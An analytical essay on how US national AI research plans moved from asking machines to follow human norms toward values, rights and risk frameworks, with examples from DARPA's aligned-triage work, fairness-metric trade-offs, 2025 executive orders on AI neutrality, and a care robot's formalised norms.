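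### How the algorithm picks a patient

Kitware's algorithm does not ask a language model whom to treat. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a separate calculation then selects the option closest to the medic's own scores. With a single attribute, this amounts to choosing the option o with the smallest value of

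d(o) = | s(o) − t |

where s(o) is the model's rating of the option and t is the medic's score.

Suppose a medic must choose whether to treat an injured attacker or his victim first, and ratings run from 0 to 1. The model might rate "treat the victim first" 0.9 for merit focus and "treat the attacker first" 0.2. A medic who scores 0.8 is 0.1 from the first rating and 0.6 from the second, so the algorithm picks the victim. A medic who scores 0.3 is 0.6 from the first and 0.1 from the second, so it picks the attacker.

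An advantage of the design is that people can inspect it. The model also writes out its reasoning for each rating, so a medic who disagrees with a choice can see whether the rating or her own score led to it. With several attributes, the calculation is less obvious because some may be irrelevant to a given decision. Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes matter.

This algorithm combines all three abilities. The language model identifies merit focus in a description of an action, the medic's scores predict what she would do, and the calculation produces a choice that conforms to those scores. But like the Etzionis' ethics bot, the algorithm conforms to one person's priorities. If she would treat the attacker last, an algorithm that does the same matches her perfectly, even if every other medic in the hospital would object.

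### What the medics trusted

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64. Participants first answered questions that measured the four attributes. They then saw decisions by an AI matched to priorities similar to their own, an AI matched to very different priorities and a baseline AI with no matching, and rated how much they trusted each decision maker.

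The aligned AI's decisions were significantly closer to the target than the baseline's on each of the four attributes. The aligned AI also did better when the researchers used real participants' scores on all four attributes at once, and its advantage held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

Participants trusted a decision maker slightly more when its choices were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. Similarity therefore accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The rest came from other factors, such as how trusting a participant was in general or whether the decisions seemed medically competent.

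The delegation figures look much more impressive. When participants had to hand the decisions to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. Both results can be true, because people can consistently choose an option they only slightly prefer.

Participants also had to choose one of the two AIs, so a medic who shared the aversion to machine decisions that Bigman and Gray found could not express it through that choice. The 85 percent figure is a preference between machines and doesn't show how often medics would rather decide for themselves.

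Kitware's two accounts of the program differ on DARPA's goal for the second phase. The first gives the goal as raising the preference for aligned decision makers over baseline systems from 60 to 85 percent. The second, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), gives it as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60 to 85 percent, which would mean that people hand over most of their decisions to machines. The first account fits the experiment that McVay and colleagues describe and is probably correct.

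The evaluation team also tested the attribute scores in a virtual reality simulation, where medics could move around and treat casualties in any order. The scores predicted some of what the medics did, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. This is evidence that the questions measure something real about medics, but it concerns predicting the behaviour of people rather than machines.

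### When the medic's priorities break a norm

Triage has some shared norms, and a few are formal. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A wounded enemy soldier who needs immediate surgery must be treated before a medic's friend with a broken wrist. An algorithm that copied a medic with a very high affiliation focus might reverse that order and so break a law that the United States has accepted.

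The demonstration in *ALIGN* includes a civilian version of the problem, in which one of two patients is a thief with the more serious injuries. The baseline language model treats the thief first because of those injuries, as most people would expect an emergency room to do. Aligning the model with someone who cares a great deal about what patients morally deserve would presumably push it toward treating the other patient first. In this case the unaligned model follows the more widely shared norm, and the researchers can measure their success by how far they move the model away from that norm.

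The conflict is less sharp when the patients' injuries are similar, because medical urgency then doesn't determine whom to treat first and a medic has to decide on some other basis. An engineer could also combine the methods, using a fixed prohibition like those in Arkin's ethical governor to exclude any order of treatment that breaks the convention, and then using the medic's scores to choose among the rest. That system would come much closer to what the norms sentence describes than either method alone. But testers would have to score separately whether it obeys the prohibition and whether it matches the medic, and a measure of trust would capture neither very well.

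### From triage to cybersecurity

DARPA originally planned to move from triage in small military units to triage after mass casualty events. The second phase began in April 2025 and, according to Kitware, extends the work to cybersecurity, where a system has to balance keeping data secret, accurate and available. Kitware still described this work as under way in January 2026. The phase also aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the AI acts without a person supervising each decision. That would make these systems the kind of autonomous agents that the norms sentence covers.

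Triage research has continued in Britain. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in March 2026, describes trials at two military sites in October 2025 that used DARPA's methods. The researchers kept merit focus and affiliation focus and added the length and quality of life a patient could expect after treatment. They measured medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and virtual reality, then showed them an AI's decisions, which either matched those priorities or did not. The medics decided whether they would delegate to this "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

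Hiding from medics that they are dealing with an AI is sensible if the question is whether people delegate to those who think as they do. But it also leaves out of the test any objection medics might have to machines themselves. A medic might trust a colleague with particular priorities but not a computer with the same ones, and in a real emergency she would know which she was dealing with. The laboratory's announcement gave no results and said that the analysis would inform its later research.

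### Measuring how hard a situation is

DARPA began its ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) program in 2024. The program aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task would be for an autonomous system, and for how ready a system is to carry it out. DARPA took the values from the Defense Department's existing ethical principles for AI. The council listed those principles under Strategy 3 in its 2020–2024 report but did not mention ASIMOV there.

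Researchers can vary the details of a drone's task in a simulation and try to score each version for ethical difficulty. Carrying blood to a field hospital across an empty desert is ethically easy, but picking out one vehicle beside a crowded market is hard, and it gets harder if the light is poor or the vehicle might be an ambulance.

The score describes the situation rather than the drone's conduct, but a test of conduct needs a similar measure. If a system behaves properly in 98 of 100 scenarios, that result may be excellent or worthless, depending on how many were easy ones set in the desert. The corner cases that the council wanted in 2016 had no such scale, so nobody could have told whether one set was harder than another.

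A tester would still need to know what the drone should do beside the market. The Defense Department's principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but they give limited help here because they mostly concern how people build and control a system. For example, a drone could keep perfect records and respond instantly to its off switch while flying far too low over the stalls.

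## How the 2023 update replaced human norms with values, rights and risks

In 2019 officials kept the norms sentence and the text around it, but for the 2023 update they rewrote Strategy 3 and removed the sentence. In the update's executive summary, the National Science and Technology Council called for research to mitigate the risks of AI, so that AI systems "reflect our Nation's values and promote equity". Strategy 3 now opens with the opportunities and risks of AI instead of what people expect of autonomous agents.

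The sentence appears nowhere else in the document, and the word "norm" does not seem to appear at all. Strategy 2, on collaboration between people and AI, no longer includes the 2016 remark that future systems must account for human social norms. The council instead asked for machines that adapt to their human teammates and anticipate their intentions.

The wording closest to the 2016 request for systems that conform to laws, social norms and ethics is in the new Strategy 9, on international collaboration. There the council wrote that people around the world understand trustworthy AI as having attributes that "conform to various ethical, legal, and societal standards", but this only explains the term. The council then listed the attributes that the United States associates with trustworthy AI, citing a December 2020 executive order on federal agencies' own use of AI. They include being lawful,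 accurate, secure and accountable, but none is similar to being considerate.

The council did mention one of people's expectations, that machines respond the same way under the same conditions. In 2016, people had supposedly expected a machine to behave like a decent person. The two expectations are compatible, since a robot could queue properly and do so the same way every day. But the council treated the newer one as a difficulty because AI systems can be unpredictable.

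The council still wrote that fully autonomous systems would be crucial in places such as automated factories and deep space.

### Five protections and a risk framework

The council built the new Strategy 3 around two documents published since the last update. The first, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, sets out five protections for everyone in America who deals with an automated system. The council lists them as safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

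If an employer uses a program to screen job applicants, the protections mean roughly that the program should work, do no harm, not discriminate and not misuse applicants' data. Applicants should also learn that a program was involved and why it rejected them, and be able to reach a person instead.

These protections are things people are entitled to, whereas the norms sentence described how a machine should behave. The last one, a human alternative, shows the difference best because the employer has to provide it by keeping somebody available to read applications, however well the program behaves. This protection would suit the participants in Bigman and Gray's studies, who disliked having machines make moral decisions at all. The protections also cover systems that only advise people, such as the program that scores loan applications for a bank officer. The narrower version of the norms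 sentence left these systems out.

The second document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Organizations can voluntarily use it to assess and manage risks to individuals, themselves and society. The council described such risks by their duration, probability, spread and severity.

A machine can break a human norm while posing almost no risk. If a robot reads a postcard on somebody's kitchen table and never tells anyone, it has broken a norm against prying but may have done no damage. Some serious risks also fall outside the norms that apply to people. For example, the council was concerned about the environmental effects of computing, but there is no human norm for how much electricity thinking may use.

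The council wanted researchers to treat the principles in these documents as "design objectives, system properties, or requirements", and left them to choose which. The three differ in how much they demand. For a voice assistant, a design objective might be to keep as few recordings as possible. A system property would be that it deletes each recording after a minute, and a requirement would be that it must do so before anyone may sell it. A tester could check the property and the requirement by timing the deletion, but an engineer could sincerely pursue the objective and still keep a great many recordings.

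### Building values into the design

The council chose *values in design* as the research field for this work. It is the study of how to build protection for selected values into a technology and the institutions around it. The council called such combinations of technology and people "sociotechnical systems".

The norms for shop assistants offered no guidance for the shop camera that memorizes the face of everyone who walks past. Someone working on values in design would start with privacy, and would not need to find a human whose behavior the camera should copy. She might have the camera blur faces outside the window, which is a technical choice, and have the shop delete its footage every night and limit who can watch it, which are policy choices.

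According to the council, this approach goes beyond analyzing a technology's effects after people start using it. The council also wanted methods that consider several values together. For example, if the shop blurs every face to protect privacy, it may be unable to identify the man who broke the window.

The council called the goal "values-aligned" AI, but this differs from the value alignment in the 2016 plan's strategy on safety. The earlier research aimed to make a system's goals match what its programmers or users intend or value. The values in Strategy 3 of the 2023 update were public ones such as equity, privacy and accountability, which a user may not share.

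### From an agent's conduct to its makers and effects

In 2016 the council wrote about AI systems much as if they were new employees who had to learn how people behave. In 2023 it treated them more like new drugs, and suggested that the controlled trials, validation and continued monitoring used for drugs and medical devices might serve as models for governing AI.

Regulators ask whether a drug works, what side effects it has and whether the company has been honest about both, but they don't expect it to follow norms. Comparing AI to a drug suits a program that predicts which patients will develop an infection, because researchers can count the patients who benefit or suffer. The comparison suits a robot in a crowded corridor less well, because a trial could show that the robot knocks nobody over, but people may also mind how it gets past them.

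Much of the research in the new Strategy 3 is about people and organizations. The council suggested exploring review boards that could steer researchers away from projects that risk harm without a clear benefit. It wanted social scientists to study how AI changes professional responsibility and "shifts accountability across institutional actors", and it sought ways for the public to influence how governments and companies use AI. It also asked how AI affects workplaces, patients and students. Under Strategy 7, on the workforce, it wrote that the people who develop, use and oversee AI should be committed to upholding the relevant values.

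This avoids one difficulty with the norms sentence, which was that a robot does not suffer from people's disapproval. A company, however, can be fined, and an engineer can lose her job. The council made the question of who should answer for which failure a subject for research, but did not decide it.

The update still discusses machines' own behavior, but mostly in Strategy 4, on safety. There the council asked for formal methods that could "characterize boundaries of behavior", and for research on systems that meet a numerical target without doing the task the target was meant to measure. Strategy 4 still covers robots that break the rules of safe operation, but the plan no longer has an obvious place for the problem of rude behavior.

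Suppose a customer sends a robot to the bakery, and it pushes past the queue. It would probably satisfy all five protections, even though it would annoy the people waiting. It hurts nobody and brings back the right loaf, so it is safe and effective in the usual sense. It pushes in front of everybody alike, so it does not discriminate. It records no personal data, a sign on it explains how it chooses its place, and anyone who objects can telephone its owner.

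Fairness, which is among the council's values, probably rules out pushing in, but it might also support serving the oldest customer first, or the one with a train to catch. Under the customers' norm, people wait in the order they arrived. An engineer who had only the value would have to choose among several fair arrangements, and would need the norm to know which one the bakery uses.

### Learning from decisions without learning the rules

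In Strategy 3, the council wrote that AI systems often do not model how people or organizations make decisions, including the legal and ethical constraints on those decisions. The systems instead analyze the results and "develop their own heuristics", or rules of thumb. The council gave this as a reason why AI makes conflicts between values more prominent. Although the point bears directly on the 2016 aim, the council did not connect it to the norms sentence.

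A supermarket might train a program on its cashiers' past decisions about selling beer. The cashiers check identification and follow the law by refusing anyone under 21, but the records include only what each customer looked like and whether the cashier made the sale. The program might learn to refuse everyone with a school backpack because that rule matches 97 of every 100 decisions. It would then sell beer to a 17-year-old without a backpack and refuse a 45-year-old teacher carrying one.

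The norms sentence is still valid as a demand despite this, because it is about behavior. People also follow norms they could not state, such as how close to stand to a colleague.

It does weaken one of the methods from 2016, training systems on difficult cases that people had already judged. Each label is the result of a judgment, and a system can match the labels for the wrong reason, as the beer program did. More varied examples, such as teenagers in suits, would help, but the engineer has to think of them first.

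The observation also points to a problem for verification, because an engineer cannot inspect a rule that the system does not contain. For a formal norm, a fairly simple remedy is to put the rule outside the part that learns. The till could block every sale of beer until it has read a date of birth from an identity card, much as Arkin's ethical governor blocks a forbidden response whatever the rest of the robot has selected.

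That remedy requires a written rule, which informal norms lack. The observation therefore barely weakens the 2016 aim for formal norms but makes it much more doubtful for informal ones.

The council wrote "often", and by May 2023 large language models were already an important exception. Models such as GPT-4, which the council mentioned under Strategy 1, learn from text that includes the rules themselves as well as the results of past decisions. But a tester would still have to check whether such a model applies the age limit at the till or uses a shortcut.

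### When definitions of fairness conflict

Values, like norms, can be hard to define precisely. The council called for metrics for accountability, fairness, privacy and bias, and in the summary it wanted these qualities to be "verifiable", a word it had applied in 2016 to conformity with laws, norms and ethics. But it warned that some well-known mathematical definitions of bias "make inherently conflicting recommendations", citing *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

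A simple case of such a conflict follows from the definitions of four common measures. Suppose a bank's program flags the loan applicants it predicts will default, and the bank refuses everyone flagged.

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who would default.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged applicants who really would default.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the program fails to flag.
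- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of applicants who would repay but whom the program flags anyway.

The correctly flagged applicants make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged applicants, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged applicants as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who would repay, gives the false positive rate:

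FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose the program is equally accurate for two groups in the sense that both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2. Half the applicants in group A would default, and a fifth of those in group B would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
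| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The bank can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since four out of five flagged applicants in each would default. But a group A applicant who would have repaid can also complain, correctly, that such applicants are four times as likely to be refused in her group as in group B. The program also fails the test of equal approval rates described earlier, because it approves 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B.

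The bank could try to equalize the false positive rates. If it keeps PPV at 0.8 and lowers group A's rate to 5 percent, the formula requires an FNR of 0.8 for that group, so the program would miss 40 of the group's 50 defaulters. If the bank instead lets group B's rate rise to 20 percent and keeps FNR at 0.2, the program would flag 16 people in group B correctly and 16 wrongly, so the group's PPV would fall to 0.5. As long as the base rates differ and the program wrongly flags some people, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups.

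Different kinds of fairness can conflict, much as the driverless car could not both obey the speed limit and keep up with traffic, although the fairness conflict is within a single value. Like "follow human norms", "be fair" cannot be put into practice until someone decides which kind of fairness matters. In 2023 the council asked for "sociotechnical mechanisms" to resolve such conflicts, but it did not say which consideration should take priority. It had also left this open when it asked for conflict resolution in 2016.

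Once the bank has chosen a definition of fairness, a tester can at least measure it, and everyone can see the trade-offs. That is not true of every value on the council's list. Autonomy, for instance, is probably as hard to measure as politeness.

In an endnote, the council added that an AI system may be biased compared with a perfect system but less biased than the people who now make the decisions, and that using it would then be preferable under some ethical frameworks. Human conduct is still the standard here, but a much lower one than in the 2016 sentence on norms, because the endnote compares the system with how people actually behave rather than how they ought to. A program slightly less prejudiced than a prejudiced loan officer would pass this comparison but still break the norm against prejudice.

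### The 2022 consultation

OSTP published its *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) in the Federal Register on February 2 and accepted public comments on the revision until March 4. As in 2018, officials limited responses to ten pages and invited suggestions for adding, removing or changing strategic aims.

This time they also suggested subjects, inviting comments on how research could address bias, the unequal treatment of demographic groups, privacy and civil liberties. They named equity and democratic values among the "core values behind America's scientific leadership", but did not mention norms. Their request therefore contained much of the vocabulary of the new Strategy 3 before anyone had responded.

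Officials also held two online sessions in late February, where each person could speak for three minutes. According to NITRD's *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2022), the officials particularly wanted to hear from groups "too often left out of the conversation".

Several respondents supported the existing strategies. GCRI (2022), a research institute that studies global catastrophes, endorsed all eight. So did USTPC (2022), the Association for Computing Machinery's US policy committee, which especially encouraged a focus on Strategies 3 and 4. BSA, a trade association for software companies, backed research on unintended bias and asked the government to support tools for managing AI risks. CITP's *Response to Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial* (2022), from researchers at Princeton, Microsoft Research and Cornell, suggested ways to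 direct resources toward problems such as equity.

MITRE (2022) proposed the largest change to Strategy 3. It recommended merging the strategy with Strategy 4, on safety and security, under the title "Ensure Trustworthy AI", or at least linking the two more closely. It argued that this would bring human-centered concerns to the attention of the technologists who build systems. The council kept the strategies separate, though it discussed them together in several places.

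These responses help explain why the council gave so much attention to bias, equity and risk, but not why it dropped the norms sentence. The council gave no reason for dropping it in the 2023 update. It reported that many respondents had reaffirmed the analysis and approach of the earlier plans, and that officials had found the 2019 strategies broadly valid. Neither remark suggests that anyone had objected to the sentence.

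The way officials put the document together may be enough to explain why the norms sentence disappeared. In 2019 they reprinted the old text, but the 2023 update includes only what the council called "relevant text" from the earlier plans, so a sentence was dropped unless someone chose to keep it. By then officials could also build on the five protections and NIST's framework, which were both finalized after the consultation closed. They may have decided that the norms sentence was wrong, or they may simply have started from newer documents that did not contain it.

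## Whose norms and values the documents mean

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council took its standard for machines from "our fellow humans". By 2019 officials were writing about "American values", and by 2023 about "our Nation's values" and equity. The wording affects whom an engineer would have to ask about how a machine should behave. Suppose an American company sells a home-help robot to a family in Osaka whose visitors take off their shoes at the front door. If the robot is to follow the norms of the people around it, it should probably clean its wheels there, though American values neither require nor forbid this.

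### Culture and religion

The council wrote in 2016 that ethical issues vary "according to culture, religion, and beliefs", and it saw "serious intellectual issues" in encoding a system of values or beliefs in software. It still thought researchers could develop "acceptable ethics reference frameworks" to guide an AI system's reasoning, but it did not say who would have to find them acceptable.

Norms vary within the United States too. If a robot in a retirement home greets everybody by first name, some residents will find it friendly and others disrespectful. An engineer could let each resident choose a greeting, but individual choice does not work in the dining room, where some residents want to say grace before anyone eats and others want their soup hot. The dining room probably has a custom already, such as a minute's pause before the soup comes out. A robot that follows human norms could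 learn that custom, but a national list of values would do little to help it decide when to serve.

### "American values" in 2019

The council took the phrase "American values" from Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and quoted it in the new box at the head of Strategy 3. President Trump's order uses the phrase four times, each time after civil liberties and privacy, so it presumably means something besides those two. The order does not define the phrase, and its section on definitions covers only "artificial intelligence" and "open data".

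The order is mostly about competition with other countries. Trump wanted to shape the worldwide development of AI "in a manner consistent with our Nation's values, policies, and priorities" and to keep American technology from "adversarial nations". A vague phrase is good enough for that purpose, because nearly all Americans would agree that a government should not use AI to find and jail its critics. But that agreement would not help an engineer decide how a robot should behave in a retirement home.

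On the page after this quotation, the National Science and Technology Council reprinted its 2016 remark that ethical issues vary with culture and religion, but it did not explain how the remark fits with the quotation.

### Equity and adaptation in 2023

Michael Kratsios wrote in his letter introducing the 2019 update that the president's initiative would ensure that AI "reflects our Nation's values". Officials under President Biden kept the phrase "our Nation's values" in 2023 and added equity.

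They made the same addition to the attributes of trustworthy AI that the council drew from Trump's order of December 2020. The first is still "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values", but the last is "advancing equity", which was not among the order's principles.

The National Science and Technology Council explained equity mainly through examples. It wrote that the benefits of AI will not be equitably distributed if only wealthy hospitals can use it, so it wanted research on making AI affordable. It was also concerned about communities missing from the data used to train AI systems.

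The council dealt with cultural variation more directly than before. It called for AI that can adapt to societies with other "legal, ethical, and political commitments" but still respects human rights and democratic values. The robot in Osaka could do both, but a chatbot could not if a country's law required it to report anyone who criticizes the president. Obeying that law would violate those rights and values, and disobeying it would mean not adapting to the country's political commitments. The council's wording suggests that human rights and democratic values take priority in such a conflict, which the earlier plans did not resolve.

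### The orders of 2025

In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which included a commitment to advance equity and civil rights. Trump revoked it when he returned to office. On January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, in which he wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

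The council had published its 2023 research plan five months before Biden's order, so agencies had not produced the plan under that order. Officials set out to replace it instead. In their April 2025 request for comments, printed in the Federal Register, they gave examples of research that the new plan might favor, including new kinds of hardware, AI for national security, robots, and research on standards, security and reliability. None of the examples mentions ethics, norms or values. But officials added that many other areas could be relevant, and the 2020 Act still requires the plan to set goals for research on ethical and legal issues, so the omission does not show that they meant to drop the subject.

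In July the administration published the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which called for the new research plan. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI Risk Management Framework, one of the two documents behind the 2023 version of Strategy 3. Because the framework is voluntary, this instruction changed the government's advice to companies but not their duties. InfoQ (2025) reported that the Action Plan also favored "ideologically neutral" models in federal contracts, and that responses to the plan were mixed.

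Later the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user has asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

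Trump presented this order as building on his December 2020 order, whose list of principles the council had also used in 2023. Biden's officials added equity to that list, while Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI".

### The case for equity and the case for neutrality

Supporters of the 2023 wording can point to systems that work badly for some people because of the data used to train them. A skin cancer detection program trained mostly on pictures of light skin may miss more cancers on dark skin. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it will continue until someone decides to correct it. On this view, pursuing equity makes the program more accurate for the people it now fails.

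Critics can reply that the council was wrong to place equity beside the nation's values, because Americans do not agree on it. Some people think fairness means treating everyone by the same rules, even if the results differ between groups. Trump also argued that the pursuit of DEI makes AI less accurate. His main example was a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. That failure was real, but the order does not connect it to research under the 2023 plan, and the council's proposal for poorer hospitals would not cause a similar one.

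Supporters of the 2025 wording can argue that people of all parties pay for the government's software and should be able to trust it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) described the order as protecting Americans from biased answers that sacrifice accuracy. At the signing, Trump made a broader claim, speaking for the public about what it wants from machines, as the council had in 2016. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

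Critics of the 2025 wording can object that DEI is the only ideology named in the order. Trump included "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts he associated with DEI. Researchers study both, and people argue about how much each explains, so a model that avoided the terms would not obviously be more neutral than one that used them. Defenders can answer that DEI is only an example, and that the rule against partisan judgments applies to every party.

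The two standards do not always conflict. Suppose 88 percent of a country's nurses are women, but women make up 97 percent of the nurses in a model's training photographs. If engineers leave the model alone, about 97 percent of its pictures of nurses may show women. If they adjust it to match the workforce, the figure is 88 percent, which is more accurate and also fairer to male nurses. But this adjustment changes how often each sex appears, and Trump's definition of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", so an engineer could reasonably ask whether he meant to forbid it. The standards conflict more clearly if somebody wants half the pictures to show men, which might encourage boys to become nurses but would misrepresent the current workforce.

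### Research plans and purchasing rules

Unlike the research plans, the 2025 order has consequences for companies. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for large language models. If a supplier breaks those terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model. In 2016 the council had suggested using federal purchasing to make suppliers meet AI standards. The order does this for neutrality, but no comparable rule requires a supplier's robot to follow a norm such as waiting its turn.

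The order has limits. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. He told the Office of Management and Budget to allow for technical limitations and, where appropriate, to exempt national security systems. Suppliers can also show they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. Still, a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may not want to maintain two versions, so the order could also affect public users.

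Comparing the 2023 plan with the 2025 order is somewhat unfair to both, because the council used equity to guide research, and agencies could largely ignore that guidance, while Trump used neutrality to decide what agencies may buy. It would be better to compare the 2023 plan with the next research plan.

### The missing successor

The new plan does not seem to have appeared. In early December 2026, the ten latest items on the White House page for the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) were dated from May 22 to October 29, and none was an AI research plan. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), OSTP's August 2026 strategy on national security technology promised more detailed strategies for particular technologies, including AI. The AI plan that OSTP "still owes" is evidently that detailed strategy, not the new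 research plan. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a July report to the president, is about the whole scientific enterprise.

There is therefore no new wording on norms or values to compare with the old, only hints about what it might be. The August strategy's list of twelve subfields of AI and autonomy includes "interpretability and control" but not ethics, although the strategy describes its lists as illustrative. Officials have said that the research plan will align with the Action Plan. Kratsios, now OSTP's director, summed up the Action Plan for a House committee in January 2026 as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. If exports are a priority, someone will have to decide which country's norms American machines should follow abroad.

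### Elections and the bakery queue

Events since 2023 suggest an argument for the older standard. When officials tie research to an administration's values, an election can reverse the aim before the researchers have finished. The council published its plan in May 2023, and less than two years later officials were asking how to rewrite it. The way people queue in bakeries did not change with the 2024 election, so an engineer who had spent those years teaching a robot to queue would not have had to start again.

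The argument works well for queuing, but less well for formal norms, because elected politicians write many of them. Trump's order on purchasing is a formal norm for federal agencies. If engineers still followed the norms sentence, a chatbot in a federal office would have to follow rules that change with the president, as the office's staff do.

Informal norms can be as contested as values. In his order, Trump gave the example of a model that told a user not to "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Hardly anyone would defend that answer, so a more ordinary case is a better test. Suppose a federal agency uses an AI assistant to summarize letters of complaint, and the assistant needs a pronoun for a transgender woman who wrote one of them. Many Americans think that courtesy requires "she", and many others think that accuracy requires "he". Each group may regard its own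 choice as ordinary decent behavior.

The sentence about norms does not settle this. Colleagues in one office might disapprove of "he" and those in another of "she", and the woman who wrote the letter may live far from both. Many people have also seen these norms change during their working lives. "Our Nation's values" is no clearer, because one side can appeal to respect and the other to honesty.

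Under equity as the council used the term in 2023, the assistant would probably write "she". The 2025 order points the other way, since Trump listed "transgenderism" among the concepts he wanted to keep out of AI models. A clerk could still ask the assistant to use either pronoun. The likely answer would therefore have changed with the administration, as the argument predicts. Under the norms sentence it would not have changed, but only because that sentence gave no answer. The assistant could avoid the problem by writing "the complainant" throughout, which would work in a short summary, though some people on both sides would mind.

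One can also reasonably reply that elected governments are entitled to set research priorities, as they routinely do. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to concentrate research money on fields such as AI, quantum science and nuclear energy. Voters who dislike these priorities can vote against the government that set them, which they can't do with an informal norm. Stable norms can also be unjust. Segregated lunch counters were an established norm in much of the South until protesters challenged them and Congress outlawed them in 1964. A machine that followed local norms there in 1960 would have refused to serve black customers.

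This reply justifies some decisions about the pronoun better than others. A government may decide whether to pay for research on how AI systems should refer to people, and how its own offices write. Neither decision settles what courtesy requires of everybody else, and researchers can study that question without the government settling it first. If researchers had labeled "she" as correct in 10,000 training examples in 2023, the next administration might have paid somebody to change every label. Both administrations could have used the same data if the researchers had instead recorded which readers objected to each wording, and how strongly.

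## Whether the aim could be put into practice

Even if people agreed on whose norms a machine should follow, engineers would still have to turn those norms into requirements they could build to, and testers would need a way to check the result. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this, dividing the work into determining what norms require of a particular machine, validating those requirements, implementing them and verifying that the machine complies.

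They do not discuss the American research plans. But their four tasks are a fair test of the norms sentence, because the tasks lead to a machine that verifiably conforms to human norms, which is what the National Science and Technology Council asked researchers for in 2016.

The main example is a care robot, still a prototype, for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. It helps the person cook pasta and calls for help after a fall. The robot should follow the norm that most people would expect of a neighbor, which is to ask before calling an ambulance and to accept a refusal from someone who is sitting up and only embarrassed.

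### Determining what the norm requires

The engineers start by listing what the robot can sense and do, because this affects which norms matter. For example, a camera that can spot a fall can also film visitors, so privacy norms matter too. The team behind the care robot chose the robot's tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's center in Barcelona.

Ethicists, lawyers, users and others then identify the principles at stake. One of them here is autonomy, or people's right to make their own decisions. No sensor can detect autonomy, so the group needs a stand-in that the robot can detect. Calinescu and colleagues use assent, which the robot can establish by asking and listening to the answer. The group then writes a rule in a small formal language. Slightly simplified, it reads:

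WHEN someone is on the floor, CALL for help within 4 minutes

UNLESS that person does not assent, THEN DO NOT CALL for 4 minutes

Some of the norm is lost when it is turned into instructions for a robot. A woman on her kitchen floor may say "Oh, don't make a fuss" to refuse help or just to be polite, but the robot has to record her answer as a yes or a no. The norm also didn't specify four minutes, so somebody had to choose that figure.

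### Validating the rule

In the 2016 plan, validation meant establishing that a system meets its user's needs. Calinescu and colleagues use the word for a check on the rules themselves, at an earlier stage. Software translates the rules into logic and searches them for faults, and it finds two in the rule about falls.

One problem is that the rule against calling for help when the woman falls and refuses it can conflict with another rule, which tells the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose she falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, so that even if the alarm sounds at the moment she falls, the robot has the second minute to call.

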